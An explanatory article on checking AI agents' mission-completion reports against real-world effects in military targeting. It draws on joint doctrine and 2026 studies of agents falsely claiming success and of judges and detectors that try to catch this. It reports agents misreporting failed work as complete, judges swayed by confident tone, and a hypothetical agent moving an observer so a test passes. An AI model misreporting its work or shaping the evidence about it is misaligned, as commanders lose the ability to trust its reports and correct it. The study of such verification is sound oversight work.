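# Confirming real-world effects before accepting an AI agent's report that a military mission is complete

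## Actions, effects and who judges them

Combat assessment is how armed forces decide whether an attack did what the commander wanted. It starts from the attacking unit's own account and adds evidence from sensors, human observers and later analysis. US joint doctrine, the common rulebook for operations involving more than one service, describes the procedure in detail, but it was written for reports from people. The same problem now arises with AI agents, which are language-model systems that act through software tools and then report what they did.

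In a hypothetical case, an air defence radar covers a valley that transport helicopters have to cross at four in the morning. A headquarters tells an AI agent to have a rocket battery destroy the radar beforehand. The agent sends a launch order through the battery's fire-control software, which returns "acknowledged". The agent then enters "strike complete" in the operations log, but the radar is still transmitting ten minutes before the crossing.

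The log entry is a completion report, in which whoever acted states that the task is done. "Done" could mean any of four things here.

- **An order sent.** The message reached the battery's software. The acknowledgement proves this much and nothing further. The crew may be sheltering from enemy fire, or waiting for someone to clear the airspace.
- **An action taken.** Rockets left the launcher. The launcher's own record would show it, as would a radio call from the crew.
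- **A hit.** The rockets struck the radar. They may instead have drifted, or lost satellite guidance to a jammer, or landed where the radar stood an hour ago.
- **An effect.** This is the change in the world that the commander wanted, as distinct from the action: a radar that cannot see the helicopters while they cross. A rocket can wreck the radar's generator and leave its crew to carry on with a spare.

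The effect can also occur when the strike misses. Suppose the radar crew see the launch, switch off and drive away, and every rocket lands in an empty field. The helicopters cross unseen, but an entry reading "radar destroyed" would still be wrong. It would also be dangerous for the return flight, because the crew can switch the radar back on. A judgment about an effect therefore needs to state when it applies.

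The agent's mistake follows from how such systems work. The language model receives its task as text and produces a request to a tool, in this case the fire-control software. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns a line of text, and the model then produces either another request or a final report. The model receives no information about the radar itself unless a tool supplies it, for instance through a sensor feed or a message from an observer. In the invented case, the only text returned concerned the order, and the model turned it into a claim about the target. Such a claim is a false success when it contradicts the actual state of the world. A pilot who sees a flash and radios "target destroyed" also goes beyond the evidence, although the pilot has observed something of the strike and the model has not.

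### Where assessment sits in the targeting cycle

US forces choose and attack targets through a joint targeting cycle of six phases.

1. **Commander's objectives, targeting guidance and intent.** The commander states what the operation should achieve. Without this nobody can say later whether a strike worked.
2. **Target development and prioritization.** Analysts work out what each candidate target does for the enemy, check that forces may lawfully attack it, and rank it against the others.
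3. **Capabilities analysis.** Planners estimate what each available weapon, or a non-lethal means such as jamming, would do to the target and its surroundings.
4. **Commander's decision and force assignment.** The commander approves targets and the staff assign them to units.
5. **Mission planning and force execution.** The units plan their missions and carry them out.
6. **Combat assessment.** The staff judge the results, and their findings feed the next round of objectives and targets.

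The agent in the invented case wrote its report during phase 5, in words that claimed a result only phase 6 could establish.

The last phase was called "assessment" until *JP 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on joint targeting, renamed it "combat assessment". The narrower label is useful because headquarters also assess whether a whole campaign is making progress, and a campaign can stall even if every strike succeeds. The same edition added a discussion of how to estimate nonlethal effects. Twenty minutes of effective jamming would serve the helicopters as well as a wrecked antenna, but a photograph of the site would show no change.

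In practice, the phases of the cycle overlap, and targets that appear at short notice go through a smaller loop inside phase 5: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Soldiers often call this loop the kill chain. In its final step, the people already involved in the engagement quickly check whether to fire again before the target moves. A fuller assessment follows in phase 6. When an official says that AI will support "the kill chain", this may or may not include the assess step.

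### The four parts of combat assessment

Battle damage assessment (BDA) is an estimate of the physical damage to the target, its loss of function and the effect on the wider system it belongs to. Collateral damage assessment covers harm to people and objects that were not the target. Munitions effectiveness assessment is a check of whether the weapon, its fuze and its guidance performed as the planners expected. The re-attack recommendation is advice to the commander on whether to strike again.

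The parts cover different questions, and a strike can do well on one and badly on another. Suppose the battery did fire, but the rockets burst forty metres short. The damage assessment shows that the antenna is scarred but the radar still transmits. The collateral damage assessment shows that a farmhouse across the road has lost its roof. The munitions assessment traces the miss to jamming of the satellite signal. That last finding changes the recommendation, because a second salvo of the same rockets would probably miss in the same way, and nobody could say whether it would land nearer the farmhouse or further from it. The staff might advise a weapon with another kind of guidance, or a different route for the helicopters. If they had looked only at the damage, firing again would have seemed the obvious choice.

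A report of "strike complete" includes none of this. Even a truthful report that the rockets had hit the radar would not address three of the four parts, and would barely begin the damage assessment.

### Who reports, who assesses and who decides

After a mission, the attacking unit files a mission report (MISREP in US usage), which usually contains the first assessment of whether it hit its target. The report covers when and where the unit attacked, what weapon it used, and what the crew saw. Video from the aircraft or the weapon may accompany it.

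Intelligence staff produce the damage assessment. At a joint headquarters, the intelligence directorate does this with help from the services' intelligence staffs and national agencies. Intelligence staff treat the mission report as one input among several and state how confident they are in their assessment. Operations staff lead the assessment of munitions effectiveness because they know the weapons and will choose the next one. The two staffs work out the re-attack recommendation together.

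The commander decides whether another strike is worth making, because that depends on priorities the commander sets. An analyst can say that a radar probably still works after the first strike, but a second strike uses up munitions, exposes crews again, takes forces away from another target and may kill civilians.

There are good reasons to keep reporting separate from assessing. A crew sees the target for a few seconds, from one angle, often through smoke, and cannot see whether the equipment inside a building still runs. Intelligence staff can wait for a second image or listen for the radar's signal. The crew also have a stake in the answer, because they have just risked their lives to deliver the weapon. But the people on the scene have the most recent information, and a forward observer with binoculars may be better placed to judge than an analyst with yesterday's satellite image. Under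 this division of labour, the crew's account still counts as evidence, sometimes the best evidence, but someone else decides whether the strike worked.

An AI agent could do the work of any of these people. In the invented case it did the attacking unit's job, so its completion report deserves no more weight than a sparse mission report. The danger grows if the same agent also does the analysts' job. If it reads "strike complete" in the log and drafts a damage estimate from that entry, the headquarters has two documents that agree but no new evidence.

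### What AI agents do in armed forces in late 2026

Definitions of an agent vary in how much independence they assume. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* describes agents as entities that perform tasks for a user, such as running a scheduled search. CSIAC's *Agentic AI Strategic Adoption in the DoD* (2025), from a US defence information centre, describes them as analysing data, making decisions and acting with minimal human intervention. An agent that only searches can misinform a commander, and one that acts can also misreport its own actions. Official accounts do not always make clear which kind they mean.

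**Target options.** The largest announced US project is Agent Network, which the Department of War (the Pentagon's current name) launched in June 2026 with its Pacific, Southern and European commands. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The department says the agents do not select or strike targets autonomously and commanders keep every decision. The project builds on the software company Palantir's work underlying the Maven Smart System, the military's main AI tool for targeting analysis. Agent Network could reach many users, since more than 100,000 personnel use Maven, according to a Pentagon official cited in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*.

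CDAO, the Pentagon office in charge, says the project ranges "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". That is compatible with the promise about commanders, but it includes the end of the kill chain as well as the beginning. Agents that scan operational systems will presumably come across mission reports. If an agent reads an unverified "target destroyed" and removes the target from the commander's options, it has in effect made an assessment, and the commander may never learn that there was a decision to make.

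**Battle management.** The US Air Force has been testing AI that drafts courses of action, which are sequences of moves to carry out the commander's intent. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) describes a simulated battle in Las Vegas in September 2025, the third in a series called DASH, in which seven software teams worked with American, Canadian and British operators. The tools produced plans in under a minute, accounting for fuel, timing, risk and routes, while people took around 19 minutes. The best tool reached 97 percent "viability and tactical validity", compared with 48 percent for the human plans. One officer called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions", and humans made the final decisions.

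Henley calls these AI tools rather than agents, and the comparison is between the best machine results and typical human ones. The scores also measure whether a plan was sound before anyone carried it out, not whether the tools could tell that it had worked. This September, Edwards (2026) covered a further round of the series in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*.

AI agents already act in cyber operations. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports on Task Force Lexington, which US Army Cyber Command set up in April 2026. The task force has planned an entire cyber protection team of agents, including network analysts. It trains them in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a working environment, and has then gradually let them into the Army's part of the Defense Department network. Human operators oversee the agents, check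 their work and retrain them before the human-machine pair moves on to its next task.

This comes closest to a rule that work must pass inspection before anything builds on it, but it may not stay so strict. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said the command opens up the framework as the agents learn, and spoke of reducing the guardrails step by step. He also said none of the agents had "strayed" so far. That is reassuring about their conduct, but an agent can stay within its permissions and still wrongly report that a patch is installed.

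The number of strikes will create pressure to extend such work to assessment. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* quotes a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, that US forces fighting Iran used AI to send over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours. The declaration concerns AI in general, not agents specifically. Those figures amount to a new target roughly every three minutes for four days and about one munition per target, so on average there was no second weapon to make up for a miss. Each target needs a damage assessment. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led US Central Command, told the same outlet that in his time the military left a lot of information unused because it did not have enough analysts. Such a shortage would affect assessing strikes as much as planning them, and agents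 are an obvious way to relieve it.

Official assurances have so far focused on the decision to strike. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, drew the line for Task & Purpose between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. A commander who is in control in that sense can still base a decision on a false report that the last strike worked. Of the three programmes, only Army Cyber Command's has a publicly described step in which a person checks an agent's finished work before the next task begins. In *Will airmen trust AI?*, Tucker (2026) expects the Air Force to need new doctrine, training and permissions to use agents. Supervising the agents one by one may not be practical. A defence intelligence security official told Defense One that tracking every agent's performance is already a major challenge. That makes it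 more important to check each report, whichever agent it comes from.

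## Setting the test of completion before the mission

Checking an agent's report requires a criterion for success. In the case of the radar in the valley, the staff could set that criterion before the launch. If they instead wait until "strike complete" appears in the log to look for evidence, there may be little left to find.

Much of the evidence is short-lived. Smoke clears, crews tow wrecks away, and a radar that falls silent at 03:40 may be transmitting again by 04:00. Some evidence has to come from before the strike. A radar's silence after the rockets land means little unless someone detected it transmitting shortly beforehand, because the crew may have switched it off for the night. ALSSA's *Operation Assessment* (2026), a manual shared by the US Army, Marine Corps, Navy, Air Force and Space Force, calls for a baseline, a measurement of conditions before the operation starts. In its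 example, proxy forces have attacked a border for two years, and the unit that now has to secure the border can compare its results with the record of those attacks.

Staffs also have to book sensors that other people want. In the procedure ALSSA describes, assessment staff work with the group that allocates collection, find out what it will not collect, and brief the gap to the commander as an added risk. A commander who learns the day before that no sensor will be watching the radar can move the crossing or find an observer, but would have fewer choices at 03:50.

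A test chosen after the report also tends to confirm it. If the log reads "radar destroyed" and the only photograph shows scorched ground, staff are likely to accept the scorched ground as proof. ALSSA warns against anchoring on a first assessment and advises staff to ask questions that could prove them wrong. For example, if enemy air defences start shooting at stealth aircraft more often, the obvious explanation is better radar tracking, so staff should ask whether radar is the source of the tracking at all. A language model that drafts an assessment from the log runs a similar risk, because its input already includes the claim it is proposing a test for.

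### From the desired effect to a request for sensors

The procedure starts by stating the desired effect specifically enough that an observer could tell if the statement were false. "Neutralise the radar" is too vague, so a better statement would be "The radar cannot track helicopters in the valley between 04:00 and 04:20." Trying to write the test can also expose a bad order. ALSSA points out that if assessors cannot work out how to assess an outcome, subordinate headquarters will probably have trouble planning for it.

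The staff then write two kinds of measure. A measure of performance gauges how well a force carried out an action, such as whether the battery fired the planned number of rockets at the right coordinates and on time. A measure of effectiveness tracks a change in the target or the adversary by comparing observations over time, such as whether the radar stopped transmitting. According to ALSSA, doing a task does not prove that it worked, because the task may have been the wrong one, the force may have done it badly, or the adversary may have countered it. In the Navy practice summarised in the manual, operations staff usually track performance and intelligence staff collect the evidence of effectiveness, much like the split between reporting a strike and assessing it.

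Measures of performance are usually easy to choose and measures of effectiveness hard, according to ALSSA. The manual's worked example illustrates the difficulty. The objective is air superiority around a capital city, and the desired effect is to reduce enemy air forces there to below 30 percent. The task is to attack airfields, and one measure of performance is the number of sorties flown. But the measures of effectiveness include "pessimistic signals" between adversaries and the number of contacts with enemy forces of platoon size or larger. Contact with an infantry platoon is poor evidence of how many aircraft can still fly. The number of take-offs from the airfields would be a much more direct measure of the effect.

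Each measure needs indicators, which are observable signs of whether the effect has occurred. ALSSA advises staff to write down their questions before looking for observations that would answer them, because those who start with indicators end up with a long list they cannot prioritize. A good indicator is relevant and observable, changes quickly enough for the answer to still matter, and can be collected with the resources available. The radar's signal could meet all of these criteria. A captured crew member's account would be relevant but would come days late.

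An indicator also needs a definition that different observers would apply in the same way. Before the ground offensive of the 1991 Gulf War, General Norman Schwarzkopf set a numerical test, requiring air attacks to degrade Iraqi armour by at least 50 percent. Masterson's *Using Assessment to Achieve Predictive Battlespace Awareness* gives the estimates for 23 February, the day before the offensive. The Joint Chiefs and Central Command estimated that 39 percent of Iraqi tanks were out of action, the Defense Intelligence Agency 16 percent and the CIA 12 percent. Experts later estimated 48 percent. For artillery, the wartime estimates ranged from 8 to 47 percent, and the later estimate was 60 percent.

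Masterson, a US Air Force officer, attributes the spread partly to agencies confusing the damage estimate with the whole process of combat assessment. The case also suggests that a threshold has limited use until everyone agrees what counts as a tank out of action and whose count to use.

The last step is to submit collection requirements, which specify what to observe, where, when, and the latest time at which the answer would still be useful. Even a perfect image of the radar at 05:00 comes too late to change a decision to cross at 04:00. Masterson describes a similar case where an anti-aircraft missile site blocks the route of a later group of aircraft. The strike crew's report, together with live imagery and signals, could quickly settle whether to hit the site again or let the next group through. But this works only if planners have thought it through in advance and set that day's collection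 priorities to match.

The wording of the request matters as well. Adam Shilling of the Center for Army Analysis, quoted by ALSSA, points out that the junior soldiers who collect many of the indicators do not share the assessors' view of the whole organisation, so assessors have to ask them very specific questions. An AI agent that receives only its own task has a similarly limited view, so it also needs specific questions.

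### The power-station example

Power stations are a standard example in US combat assessment training. The Joint Targeting School's *Combat Assessment Course Syllabus* (2026) includes a two-hour exercise in which students assess the physical and functional damage to a power station. The course teaches the method in *Methodology for Combat Assessment*, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff list as an instruction dated July 2021.

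Signs away from the power station can be more informative than damage to the station itself, because they show whether anyone has lost electricity. A hole in the roof of the turbine hall does not prove that the turbines have stopped, and even if they have, the grid may bring in power from elsewhere.

Suppose aircraft attack the station at 21:00 to cut mains power to an air defence headquarters before a raid at 01:00. A second attack would have to take off by 23:30, so information arriving after that can't help the staff decide whether to strike again. The measure of performance is whether the bombs hit the planned transformers. The measure of effectiveness is the change in the headquarters' mains supply since before the attack. Four indicators away from the station could help the staff assess that change, but each has another possible explanation that they should consider beforehand.

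| Indicator | What to request | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Dark windows in the district that the station supplies | Images at 20:30 and 21:30, from the same angle | A blackout order after the attack |
| Backup generators starting | Heat or exhaust at the headquarters' generator building, from 20:30 | A precaution after an air raid warning |
| A change in activity at the dependent headquarters | Its radio traffic, compared with a normal evening | An order to keep radio silence |
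| Local news of a power cut | Broadcasts and online posts from 21:00 | Rumour, propaganda or an unrelated fault |

The requests have to be made before the mission. Lit windows, for example, are useful evidence only after dark, and without the 20:30 image nobody would know how many were lit before the attack. News may arrive too late for the 23:30 decision but still help analysts the next day.

The generators can indicate success or failure, depending on the desired effect. A generator that starts at 21:01 is good evidence of success if the aim was to cut mains power, but if the aim was to shut down the headquarters, it is evidence that the headquarters can carry on. A staff that had written only "disable power station" could interpret the sign either way, and would probably choose the interpretation that agreed with the pilots. How long the outage will last is a separate question that depends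 on repairs and spare equipment.

A staff may not have time to build such a list when a target appears at short notice. The Joint Targeting School teaches damage indicators by type of target, including bunkers, fuel depots and ships, so staff can start from a standard list and adapt it.

### A written completion condition for an agent

The same preparation can go into an agent's task as a written completion condition. Fixed before the agent starts, the condition states what must be true, who must observe it and by when, and what result counts as failure. For the valley crossing, a bad condition and a better one might look like this.

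| | Bad condition | Better condition |
|---|---|---|
| **State** | Message sent to the battery and acknowledged | No radar covering the route transmits from 03:50 until the last helicopter has left the valley |
| **Observer** | The agent, from the software's reply | A listening post that took no part in the strike and heard the radar before it |
| **Deadline** | None | First report by 03:52, then an immediate warning of any signal until the crossing ends |
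| **Failure** | The software returns an error | Any such signal after 03:50, no report by 03:52, or no signal heard before the strike |

The bad condition is easy to meet, as the agent in the original example did. Under the better condition, a missing report counts as a failure, because otherwise a broken radio at the listening post would look like a successful strike. The better condition also allows for a crew that has switched the radar off and may switch it on again. The helicopters can begin crossing after the first report, but they lose permission if there is a later signal, so they need a way to turn back.

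Vague wording can make a completion condition unreliable. ALSSA's sample checklist for an amphibious landing requires "no significant enemy combat power" able to affect the landing within eight hours, and a note tells staff to define "significant". If they leave the word undefined in an agent's task, the agent will have to interpret it, and nobody may notice which meaning it used.

A condition should also allow for an agent that was right not to act. In *Callability Is Not Operability*, a study of how agents use software tools, Wang (2026) scores whether the requested state came about separately from whether the agent acted correctly. An agent told to update a record only if nobody else has changed it is right to stop when it finds a change, even though the update never happens. Similarly, an agent may have orders to withhold the launch order if civilians are near the radar. If a bus stops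 beside the radar and the agent holds back, the agent has acted correctly and the radar still works. The log should record both facts, because the helicopter crews need to know about the radar.

### Whether checking the end state reduces false claims

Wang starts with tools that an agent can use correctly and still not know what happened. If the reply to an order gets lost, the agent sees only a timeout, whether or not the order went through. Sending the order again could repeat the action, which for a rocket battery could mean a second salvo, while not sending it could leave the task undone. Better reasoning cannot guarantee the right choice when two situations look identical to the agent but call for opposite actions.

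Wang compared matched pairs of agent runs in simulated software environments to measure how much the tools themselves matter. Both runs in a pair had the same task, starting state, deliberate fault and language model. In the test of final claims, only one run in each pair could check the requested end state against authoritative evidence. The faults made the tools report success when the requested state did not hold, or failure when it did. Wang scored each run against the actual state of the system and ignored the agent's own account.

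Checking the end state reduced wrong final claims by 27.8 percentage points across 144 matched pairs, a net difference of 40 runs (95 percent confidence interval, 18.1 to 37.5 points). In a smaller test, tasks had only partly succeeded and the replies overstated the result. The check raised the share of correct claims in that test by 51.9 points, but the interval was wide, from 25.9 to 77.8, because there were only 27 pairs.

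The gain varied widely between models. It was 47.9 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 35.4 for Qwen 3.7 Plus and zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, which already reported cautiously enough to avoid these errors. A headquarters therefore cannot assume that its own agent would improve by the average of 28 points. It still needs the check even if its agent is cautious, because an agent that declines to claim success avoids a false report, but the commander still does not know whether the radar works.

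In another of Wang's comparisons, tools that could recognise a repeated order reduced duplicate actions by 56.9 points across 72 pairs, with an interval of 37.5 to 76.4. A completion condition that treats silence as failure should therefore tell the agent to check whether the battery has fired before it considers resending the order, and to pass the question to a person if it cannot find out.

These results apply only partly to military use. Wang caused the faults deliberately, so the figures do not show how often agents make false claims in ordinary work. The agents that could check had reliable evidence of the true state, which software can often provide. A headquarters judging the condition of an enemy radar has to rely on sensors that can be wrong. The experiment also compared checking with not checking, so it does not show whether tests written early work better than tests written late.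 The case for writing them early rests on the practical points about short-lived evidence, scarce sensors and biased judgment.

### When the condition holds and the purpose fails

A mission can pass a fixed test without achieving its purpose. The power station might shut down while the headquarters keeps running on generators, or the radar might stay silent while soldiers with shoulder-fired missiles wait further up the valley. An agent with some control over the evidence could make this worse. If it also schedules the listening post, moving the post out of range, even for an unrelated reason, would produce the silence that the test requires. The observer should therefore be outside the agent's control.

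A damage assessment can also make a successful mission look like a failure. Masterson recounts a case from the 1991 war in which a US ground commander asked for air support to stop a superior Iraqi force from engaging the commander's troops. The only aircraft that could arrive in time were B-52 bombers carrying unguided bombs, which were poorly suited to hitting moving armour. Later images showed craters in the desert and no destroyed vehicles. The damage assessment was "no apparent damage", and the munitions assessment found that the bombers had carried the wrong weapons. But the Iraqi force had retreated without engaging, so the mission counted as a success.

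This is a good argument against using damage as the test, but a weaker one against setting a test in advance. The request was to keep the enemy from engaging US troops. The mission would have passed a test based on that request, with an observer watching the Iraqi force. The damage test failed because damage is the usual means of stopping an armoured force, and this force turned back without it.

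Still, a staff that sets the test in advance cannot foresee everything. ALSSA gives the example of a unit that counts tips from local people about enemy fighters. The number rises as people come to trust the unit, and may later fall because few fighters remain. Under a rule that tips must keep rising, the operation would be judged a failure just as it succeeded. ALSSA therefore advises reading related indicators together, and tells assessors not to ignore important events just because the collection plan left them out.

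Staff can catch some of these problems before the mission by asking how the condition could be met while the helicopters were still in danger. They might think of the missile team, for example, and add a search of the slopes to the plan. For problems they miss, a person needs the authority to overrule the test, which brings back the risk of fitting the test to the report. One safeguard is to keep the original failure in the log and record the commander's decision beside it, with the reason and the new evidence. The agent should not be able to change either entry, or to rewrite its own condition once the task has begun.

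## How much the first report is worth

In the first minutes after a strike, a headquarters may have only the account of whoever carried it out. US joint doctrine gives such an account limited weight. An airburst weapon, for example, explodes above a target and scatters fragments over it. If the crew report a detonation but there is no imagery or cockpit video, the suggested label for the damage is POSSIBLE, the lowest of three confidence labels for physical damage. POSSIBLE means a probability below 50 percent, PROBABLE means 50 to 94 percent, and CONFIRMED means 95 percent or higher.

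An honest crew may be unable to tell from the cockpit whether the weapon hit its target. A detonation shows that the weapon worked, but a burst in the wrong place can look much the same as a hit. Fragments also make small holes, so a ruined antenna may look intact from the air.

### What the attacking unit can see

A unit knows more about its own part in the attack than about the target. A pilot sees the target only briefly, and the crew of a rocket battery may be tens of kilometres away and see only the launch. Neither can tell whether a supposed radar was a decoy.

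The claims in a mission report deserve different amounts of trust. Staff can usually accept "six rockets fired at 03:41" unless something contradicts it, but "radar destroyed" needs evidence from another source. While they wait for that evidence, they can estimate the damage from the reported firing and the weapon's known performance.

An AI agent that has seen only a software reply knows less than the rocket crew. But its advantage as a reporter is that researchers can run it thousands of times on tasks with known outcomes and count how often it is wrong.

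### How often agents claim success after failing

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, made such a count on two existing sets of tests. In the first, AppWorld, agents write code to do chores in simulated personal apps, such as paying a friend or ordering goods. Test programs then check in the apps' databases whether the agent made the right changes. The agent also enters "success" or "fail" in a status field, so Advani could compare the claim with the result without interpreting the agent's wording. Of 1,879 failed runs in which the agent entered a status, it falsely entered "success" in 1,425, or 75.8 percent.

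The figure comes from older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and it does not cover every failure. Advani left out 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without entering a status. The figure also excludes two agent designs that entered "success" whenever they stopped, regardless of the outcome.

When agents failed, they falsely claimed success more often on easy tasks (88.2 percent of failures) than on the hardest ones (70.1 percent). On the easy tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had made 23 calls to the apps on average, compared with 37 for those that admitted failure, so many seem to have stopped looking early. Easy tasks may well fail less often, but a headquarters that checked only its difficult missions would miss these false reports.

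The second set of tests, tau2-bench, has agents handle customer-service conversations for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. It checks whether the company's records or the customer's service ended up as the task required. Advani examined 9,876 conversations by eight newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agents failed in 1,730 of them. They claimed success in 616 of these, or 36 percent, and admitted the problem in 753. In the other 361, the closing message was unclear.

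GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13 percent of its failures. Qwen3-Max-Thinking did so in 79 percent, although its developers had trained it to reason at length before answering. Advani found that much of its reasoning explained why the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

The type of task mattered too. False successes made up 45 percent of failures in the airline tasks and a similar share in the shop tasks, but only 3 percent in the telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer can operate the phone and see whether the service works. The listening post in the valley can similarly detect whether the radar is transmitting. Advani treats the link between this kind of check and the lower share of false successes as a hypothesis, because only one setting allowed such checks, it had 15 false successes, and it differed from the others in other ways.

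Robot tasks are closer to a strike or a delivery, because the agent has to change something physical. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex running GPT-6 Astra, on 30 tasks with simulated robot arms, such as setting a table or fitting a graphics card into a computer. Each agent decided when it had finished. A separate program then judged the result from the recorded positions of the objects, and the agent did not see the verdict.

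Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1 percent of its failed runs and Codex in 70.9 percent. In one failed run, Codex had to stand dominoes in a row so that they would topple onto a bell. It reported placing four upright dominoes, mentioned that one had fallen over, and still declared the task complete. Anyone who read the whole message could have spotted the failure, but software that reads only the completion signal would have passed it on as a success.

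### The chance that a claim is true

These percentages are the share of failures in which the agent still claims success. A commander who receives a claim of success does not yet know whether the mission failed, and so needs to know what share of such claims are true. That share also depends on how often the agent succeeds.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 80 of 100 missions, reports every success, and also claims success in 75.8 percent of its failures. Headquarters receives 80 true claims and about 15 false ones, so about 84 percent of the claims are true. On harder missions, a similar agent might succeed in only 30 of 100. If it claims success in 82.1 percent of its failures, headquarters receives 30 true claims and about 57 false ones, so about 34 percent of the claims are true. Both success rates are assumptions chosen to show the effect of difficulty.

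In general, if *s* is the success rate and *f* is the share of failures in which the agent claims success, the chance that a claim is true is

*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *f*)

provided that the agent reports every success. The robot tests support that assumption. Bai and colleagues found that 26.0 percent of Claude Code's completion claims and 21.8 percent of Codex's were false. Those figures fit the other published rates only if practically every successful run ended in a claim.

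The team also tried five of the tasks on a real robot arm, where the success rate fell to 39.4 percent for Claude Code and 56.9 percent for Codex. They did not publish false-claim rates for the real arm, so the table shows how reliable a claim would be if the agents reported results as they did in simulation.

| Case | Success rate | Failures claimed as success | Chance that a claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
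| Easier missions, AppWorld claim rate | 80% (assumed) | 75.8% | 84% |
| Codex, simulated robot | 72% | 70.9% | 78% (measured) |
| Claude Code, simulated robot | 70% | 82.1% | 74% (measured) |
| Codex, real robot | 56.9% | 70.9% (from simulation) | 65% |
| Claude Code, real robot | 39.4% | 82.1% (from simulation) | 44% |
| Harder missions, Claude Code's claim rate | 30% (assumed) | 82.1% | 34% |

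The customer-service agents' claims of success were more reliable than the robots'. The agents succeeded in 8,146 conversations, and if they reported all of those successes, about 93 percent of their claims of success were true. Counting all the unclear messages as false claims would lower that to 89 percent. The agents' claims were more reliable mostly because they succeeded more often and were more likely to admit failure when they failed.

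None of these figures reaches the 95 percent that doctrine requires for CONFIRMED, and two would fall under POSSIBLE. The comparison is loose because the doctrinal labels describe physical damage, while the tests measured whole tasks. But it suggests that a single rule such as "treat an agent's report as PROBABLE" would be wrong for some missions.

The agent's claim often adds very little to what a commander already knows. In the last row of the table, a commander who knew only that such missions succeed 30 percent of the time would raise that estimate to 34 percent after reading "strike complete". An agent with the same reporting habits would have to succeed in 94 percent of missions for its claims to be 95 percent reliable, and at that success rate the commander could be almost as confident without the report.

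An agent's claims of success are much more reliable if it rarely makes them after failing. If an agent still succeeded in only 30 percent of missions but claimed success in 13 percent of its failures, as GPT-5.2 did in customer service, its claims would be true 77 percent of the time. It would be no better at destroying radars, but its reports would be useful. When choosing between two agents, a headquarters should therefore compare how they report failures as well as how often they succeed.

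In the robot tests, an admission of failure deserved more trust than a claim of success, because nearly every run without a completion claim had failed. The headquarters could start planning another strike based on such an admission, but it would still want to check before firing.

### Why another language model often misses false claims

A second language model could read the record of the agent's work and judge whether the task is done. Advani tested five such judges on 295 of the customer-service conversations, with several versions of the instructions. The score was the chance that a judge would find a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge would score 1. The best result was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Advani removed the agent's closing message. That judge scored 0.63 when given the full task specification,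 including requirements the agent had not seen.

The judges seem to have relied on the agent's tone. Three of them rated conversations with confident completion language as more complete than those with admissions of failure, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, regardless of the actual outcome. This is a serious weakness in a judge meant to detect false successes, which almost always come with a confident message. After a strike, such a judge may approve a report of "radar destroyed, all rockets on target" because it sounds successful.

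Advani also reports a best score of 0.54 on AppWorld, where the judges saw only a list of the agent's calls to the apps. This low score is weaker evidence against the judges because the test compared false successes with admitted failures, and a judge that correctly called both groups failures would also have scored about 0.5.

A simple statistical program did better than the judges in customer service. It learned which words and phrases tend to accompany false success, without understanding the task. When Advani had each method flag the most suspicious 10 percent of conversations, the program caught 72 percent of the false successes and the best judge caught 13 percent. However, half of the program's alarms were false, and it worked much less well when it was trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. It needed 50 to 100 labelled examples of each outcome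 to recover most of the lost accuracy. A headquarters would first have to collect reports of that many strikes with known results, and could then use the program to decide which new reports to check first.

Judges do better when they have evidence of the result itself. Bai and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the last camera images each robot agent received before claiming completion, without the rest of the record. It recognised 70.2 percent of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9 percent of Codex's, and accepted at least 95 percent of the true ones. Codex was running the same model, so in a fresh session the model could often detect failures it had missed while doing the task. Claude Code had made 69.7 percent of its false claims without taking another look, and Codex had made 92.1 percent of its false claims that way.

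The robot judge was a much newer model than Advani's, which may explain part of the difference between their results. The robot figures also cover only 23 of the 30 tasks. The researchers left out six in which a final image does not reliably show the outcome, such as whether the robot had played the right tune. An image does not reliably show whether a radar is still transmitting either, so a judge with a sharp photograph of the antenna might do no better than one with the log.

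Checking individual steps is a poor substitute for checking the result. In a smaller test, Bai and colleagues added automatic reports of failed grasps and placements. Success did not improve. The share of failed runs that ended in a completion claim fell from 87.5 to 81.2 percent, a difference of only one run, since each group had 16 failures.

*MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from judges on office-style tasks, in which three small open models had to read files or find documents. The judges received the files and the agent's final report, with or without the full record of its work, and scored between 0.72 and 0.84 on the same kind of scale. Adding the record did not reliably help. On one of the models, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.79 with the final report and 0.72 with the record added, perhaps because the record contained many irrelevant errors and drafts. The researchers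 also caused the failures themselves by withholding files or breaking tools, so some of the higher score may come from signs of that sabotage.

Xu and colleagues scored higher still, 0.91 to 0.93, with a detector that uses the agent model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it works. The detector needs access to those activations, which a military customer may not have if a company hosts the model.

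### How circumstances change an agent's reports

The same agent can report more or less honestly depending on the task and how its instructions describe it. In their tests, Xu and colleagues counted a report as unfaithful if it implied that the agent had done the task as asked when it had not, such as when the agent used a different source without saying so. A military agent might do the same if it could not open tonight's image of the radar site and described yesterday's instead, without mentioning the date.

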